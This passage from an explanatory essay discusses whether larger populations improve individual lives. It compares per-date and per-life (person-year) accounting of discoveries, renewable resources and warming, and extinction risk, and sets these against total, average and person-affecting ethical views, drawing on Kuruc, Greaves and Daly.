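The most useful missing number for income is the value of resources that people now use for free. Some governments have started to charge for groundwater or sell fishing quotas, and the prices show what the resource was already worth. Economists could collect these prices and add the missing income to the 3%. If the total came to 6% or 8%, Eden and Kuruc's conclusion would hold even with the lowest population–productivity elasticity considered earlier, 0.17, but at 20% it would depend on which elasticity is right.

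They would also need to separate substitution from invention. One way is to study sudden shortages, such as a ban on exports of a metal, and measure how much the metal's users cut back before anyone had time to invent a replacement, and again ten years later.

To judge the effect on wild species, researchers need to know how much habitat disappears when the population grows and policy stays the same. They could compare neighbouring districts that have similar rules, soils and incomes but different rates of population growth, and use satellite images to measure how much land farmers cleared. They would also have to count land cleared elsewhere to grow the districts' imported food. If habitat loss were close to proportional to population, a larger population could be richer and still leave much less room for other species.

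## Whether earlier discoveries make any individual life better

The 3.7% gain in productivity from an extra billion people comes from comparing two worlds on the same date, by which time more people have lived in the larger one. Economists nearly always make this per-period comparison. A per-life comparison matches people by the order in which they live, so the 200-billionth person in one world is compared with the 200-billionth in the other. In *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (revised November 2024), Kuruc argues that this person may well be no better off in the larger world, although he also co-wrote two of the studies that find larger populations richer.

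He starts from a remark by the economist Edmund Phelps, who wrote in 1968 that he wouldn't rerun history with half as many people "for the fear of losing Mozart in the process". If one birth in 50 billion produces a Mozart on average, halving the population doubles the expected wait for him but also halves the number of people born each year. About 50 billion people are born before him either way, so the smaller population delays his music without depriving more people of it.

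### Counting person-years

The same reasoning applies to technology. A person-year is one year of one person's life, so ten people who live through a year add ten person-years. With λ = 1 and a constant share of people in research, the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = θ × N × A^(−β)

where θ combines the share of researchers with how productive they are. As before, A^β rises by βθN each year. N people live N person-years in that time, so each person-year adds βθ. After n person-years, productivity is

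A = (A₀^β + βθn)^(1/β)

This formula doesn't include the date or the size of the population. A larger population reaches the nth person-year sooner, but has the same technology when it does. This holds for any β, so it doesn't matter how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose a cure for some disease takes 500 billion person-years to discover. Five billion people would find it after 100 years, and ten billion would find it after 50. The table is based on an example of Kuruc's, but with half as many people. Each person lives for 100 years, and either five billion people live in each of two successive centuries or all ten billion live in the same century.

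| | Five billion in each of two centuries | All ten billion in one century |
|---|---|---|
| Cure arrives | after 100 years | after 50 years |
| People who never have the cure | 5 billion | none |
| People who have it for half their lives | none | 10 billion |
| People who have it all their lives | 5 billion | none |
| Person-years without the cure | 500 billion | 500 billion |
| Person-years with the cure | 500 billion | 500 billion |

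Having everyone live at the same time helps the half who would otherwise have died before the cure and does equal harm to the half who would have had it from birth. Kuruc mentions that someone who values equality could still prefer this arrangement, because everyone would share the benefit.

None of this contradicts the growth models. The larger population really is more productive on any given date.

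### What breaks the tie

The tie is exact only if λ is 1. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work and λ is 0.75, ten billion people need about 59 years to find the cure instead of 50. They live 595 billion person-years without it instead of 500 billion, so each life is better with fewer people alive at a time. If collaboration raises λ to 1.1, they live 467 billion person-years without it, so a larger population is better.

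*Climate change and optimum population* (Greaves, 2017) gives another reason why fewer people at a time might learn more per person-year. Researchers can learn from the failures of those who worked before them, but often not from the failures of those working at the same time. Greaves also expects, however, that a larger population would put a bigger share of its people into research. She notes that a world of ten people would be too busy growing food to improve solar panels. This effect must hold for tiny populations, but it matters little for a choice between eight billion people and nine billion.

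In Kuruc's model, a larger market doesn't draw a bigger share of people into research, because more customers raise the value of a patent and the value of ordinary work equally. But the model has only one period and treats all products alike, so it doesn't cover a rare disease with too few patients for a drug company to recover its costs before its patent expires.

Larger populations have an advantage if knowledge can be lost, as it was when the Tasmanians stopped making bone tools. In the example of the cure, doubling the population brings the 500-billionth person-year forward by 50 years, which leaves less time for knowledge to disappear. In Kuruc's simplest version, the larger population's productivity at that point is about 5% higher if forgetting lowers productivity by 0.1% a year, and 16% higher if forgetting lowers it by 0.3%. Knowledge may also last longer when it is used heavily,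 which would favour larger populations further.

Nobody has good estimates of how fast knowledge is lost. Kuruc finds that when λ is 0.75, people in the smaller population still have better technology if 0.1% of knowledge is lost each year, but people in the larger population do if the loss is 0.3%. Current evidence can't distinguish between those rates, so it can't show which population size gives each person better technology.

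### How many lives fit into history

People who give less weight to wellbeing simply because it comes later have a reason to prefer the larger population, because the same lives and discoveries then come sooner. Greaves notes that almost all moral philosophers who have written on this kind of discounting reject it. It is hard to see why an identical history would be better if it took 500,000 years instead of a million.

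A limit on how long humanity lasts provides a stronger reason. If an asteroid were certain to end human life in 200 years, a constant population of five billion would live a trillion person-years before it struck, half of them with the cure. A population of ten billion would live two trillion, three-quarters of them with the cure. The first trillion person-years are the same in both histories, so the whole gain comes from the additional lives, which have the best technology because they come last.

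Kuruc works through other ways in which humanity might end. The table gives his results for λ = 1 and no forgetting.

| What ends humanity | Number of people who ever live, if the population is larger | Average living standard over all lives |
|---|---|---|
| An event outside human control, such as an asteroid | Higher | Higher |
| A dangerous invention | Same | Same |
| One destructive person, with the same risk from each person-year | Same | Same |
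| A danger that better technology reduces | Higher | Higher |
| Too many people at once, through ecological collapse | Higher or lower | Higher or lower |
| Birth rates that stay below replacement | Higher | Higher |

If some invention would end humanity, and collaboration makes large populations more productive at research per person, a large population would reach that invention after fewer person-years than a small one. Fewer people would then ever live.

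Crowding needn't favour a smaller population either. If N people face a yearly risk p of extinction, the expected number of future person-years is N ÷ p. Five billion people with a risk of 0.1% can expect five trillion. Ten billion people could expect 6.7 trillion with a risk of 0.15%, but only 3.3 trillion with a risk of 0.3%. A smaller population gives more people a chance to live only if the risk rises more than proportionally with population size. Kuruc says little is known about whether it does.

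Kuruc cites a 2023 forecasting tournament in which people with strong forecasting records gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and experts on particular dangers gave 6%. Both groups put the risk from natural causes at only 0.004%, so asteroids add little to the case for a larger population. Kuruc thinks the most likely single model is one with human-made dangers and λ = 1, in which a larger population only speeds up history. He still concludes that a larger population probably increases how many people ever live, because it does so in several of the other models. That conclusion is tentative, since he doesn't estimate how likely each model is.

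Comparing life by life also changes what is worrying about Jones's Empty Planet. If today's population shrinks by 1% a year forever, people will live about 825 billion more person-years, and productivity will level off at about 1.58 times today's. A constant population would live the same number of person-years and reach the same productivity in the next century. Over those person-years, nobody in the shrinking world has worse technology than their counterpart in the constant one, but the shrinking world loses everyone who would have lived afterwards.

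### Resources that renew by the calendar

When λ is 1, the benefit of ideas disappears in the per-life comparison, but part of the environmental cost remains. How much remains depends on whether a resource runs down as people use it or renews itself each year.

An oil field with enough oil for 500 billion person-years can supply five billion people for a hundred years or ten billion for fifty. Rain, harvests and forest growth, however, depend on how many years pass. The larger population would receive only fifty years of rain instead of a hundred, so each person would get half as much per year. Forests and fish stocks would also have less time to recover between one person's use and the next.

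This turns the income gain that Eden and Kuruc find into a small loss. In a per-life comparison with λ = 1, the 0.30% gain in income that 1% more people bring through ideas disappears, leaving only the 0.03% loss from sharing natural resources. An extra billion people would then make each person up to 0.3% poorer, with a smaller loss if much of it comes from minerals and fuels that run down with use. Kuruc (2026) finds little evidence that the extra resources per person from a falling population would raise living standards much.

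Carbon dioxide behaves partly like oil. Greaves emphasizes that peak warming depends almost entirely on the total amount people ever emit, not on how fast they emit it. She imagines "population spreading", in which the same number of people live out the fossil-fuel era over a longer time, each with the same lifetime emissions. Yearly emissions fall, but the planet eventually gets just as warm.

Suppose everyone emits 4.5 tonnes of CO2 a year until cheap clean energy arrives. If inventing it takes 500 billion person-years, a population of five billion and a population of ten billion both emit 2.25 trillion tonnes in total, enough for about 1°C of warming. If clean energy arrives in 50 years whatever the population, the smaller population causes half as much warming as the larger one. Budolfson and colleagues assumed that emissions per unit of output fall on a fixed schedule. If the fall depends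 on the number of researchers instead, their estimate of 0.08°C of extra warming is too high.

Greaves thinks spreading people out over time could still help. A given set of solar panels collects the same amount of sunlight each year however many people share the energy, so with fewer people alive at a time, clean energy can meet more of each person's needs. She guesses that this effect outweighs any slowdown in research and that a smaller population would lower total emissions, but she says she has neither hard data nor rigorous theory to support this.

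Slower warming can also do less damage, even if the peak is the same. Trees can shift their range by about one kilometre a decade and rodents by about 12, while climate zones may move by 10–20 kilometres a decade and possibly by as much as 70. Farmers need a full growing season to test a new crop. In the standard version of DICE, damage depends on how warm the planet is, not on how fast it is warming. This omission is small for realistic changes in birth rates, since an extra 0.08°C by 2200 speeds up warming by less than 0.05°C per century.

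Kuruc and Greaves both compare lives rather than dates, but they reach different conclusions because Kuruc mostly studies technology, which accumulates through people's work, while Greaves also considers natural processes, whose pace doesn't depend on that work.

### Ten billion people, but not all at once

Herman Daly had chosen the same unit long before. In the 1982 review that McDonagh reprints, he agreed with Simon that ten billion people are better than two billion, provided they are "not all alive at the same time". He wanted the largest number of people ever to live at a standard sufficient for a good life, and saw no point in adding lives of misery. Daly explained in *The Big Population Question* that this means making humanity last longer, but not forever.

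Kuruc's asteroid gives humanity a reason to hurry, but Daly feared that too many people living at once would ruin the land for those who come later. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the Earth can support five billion people indefinitely, but that ten billion would make it uninhabitable after 150 years. The larger population would live 1.5 trillion person-years. The smaller one would pass that total after 300 years, unless something else ended humanity first. If the yearly risk of that is constant, the larger population has more expected person-years only if the risk exceeds about 0.46% per year, or 37% per century. Even the experts' estimate of 6% by 2100 is far below that.

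So if Daly is right about the land, he is also right about the number of lives. But a billion more people might cause damage that nature or later inventions can repair, or might mainly destroy species that humans can live without. In either case, spreading people out over time would not allow many more of them to live.

### What an extra life is worth

Whether more lives are a benefit depends on one's moral view. The total view adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so an extra good life improves the world unless it reduces other people's wellbeing by more than it adds. On this view, a larger population achieves nothing if the same lives just happen earlier, but any increase in the total number of good lives could outweigh a great deal of environmental damage.

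An average view counts an extra life as an improvement only if that life is better than the average. It favours the larger population in the asteroid example, where the additional people have the best technology. But few philosophers accept the view, partly because it implies that if everyone's life were terrible, adding people whose lives were slightly less terrible would make the world better.

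Comparisons by date can suggest another rule, which adds up the average wellbeing at each moment over time. Greaves thinks writers on population often rely on something like it without saying so. By this rule, a century with five billion people counts for as much as one with ten billion at the same average wellbeing, so stretching out the years before severe warming looks like an improvement even if no life gets better. The early death of anyone below average also counts as an improvement, however good that person's life is.

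The Population Wellbeing Initiative's *New to PWI's Research*, a guide to a Texas research group's work, describes a related flaw in adding up the averages of separate groups, which is that the total can rise even when everyone is worse off. Suppose Ann's wellbeing is 10, and Ben's and Carl's are 2 each. If Ann and Ben belong to one generation and Carl to the next, the averages are 6 and 2, for a total of 8. If each of them loses a point and Ben is born into Carl's generation instead, the averages are 9 and 1, for a total of 10. Higher average income on every future date is therefore weak evidence that history as a whole goes better.

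The choice of view also affects climate policy. In *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues calculated the best path for cutting emissions under both the total and the average view, and found that the path depends importantly on which view we adopt.

### People already alive

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and nobody is worse off for never having been born. On this view, the happiness of extra people is no reason to create them, but their discoveries still count if they help people who would exist anyway.

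This view is the best reply to Kuruc's result. A patient with an incurable disease wants the cure this decade, and it doesn't help them that the cure will arrive after the same number of person-years whatever the population size. Kuruc accepts that people alive today might hope for more births for this reason. He answers that others lose when they gain, because people who would have lived after a discovery now live before it.

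After a few generations, a world with higher birth rates would contain almost nobody who would have lived in a world with lower ones. Daly once suggested that birth control might only postpone a particular person's existence, and McDonagh replied that even a moment's delay would mean a different sperm and so a different child. The extra people who live before the cure haven't lost the chance to live after it, since they would otherwise not have lived at all. On a person-affecting view, the patient gains and nobody loses in the way Kuruc describes.

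The same reasoning removes most of the long-term environmental damage from the comparison. The people who suffer from a hotter climate in 2200 would not have existed if birth rates had been lower, so as long as their lives are worth living, the larger population hasn't made them worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this problem famous in 1984, and many people take it as a reason to reject the view. Anyone who uses the view to defend a larger population has to apply it to both the benefits and the environmental damage.

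People alive today would gain only a little, and only after decades. If a billion extra babies were born now and the usual share of them started research at 25, then with λ = 1, β = 3.1 and productivity growing at 1% a year, productivity would be about 1.2% higher after 50 years and 1.8% higher after 75. Someone who is 20 now would see no benefit before the age of 45 and a gain of about 1.2% at 70. Someone who is 60 now would help pay for the children's schools and would probably die before the discoveries those children made as adults had much effect.
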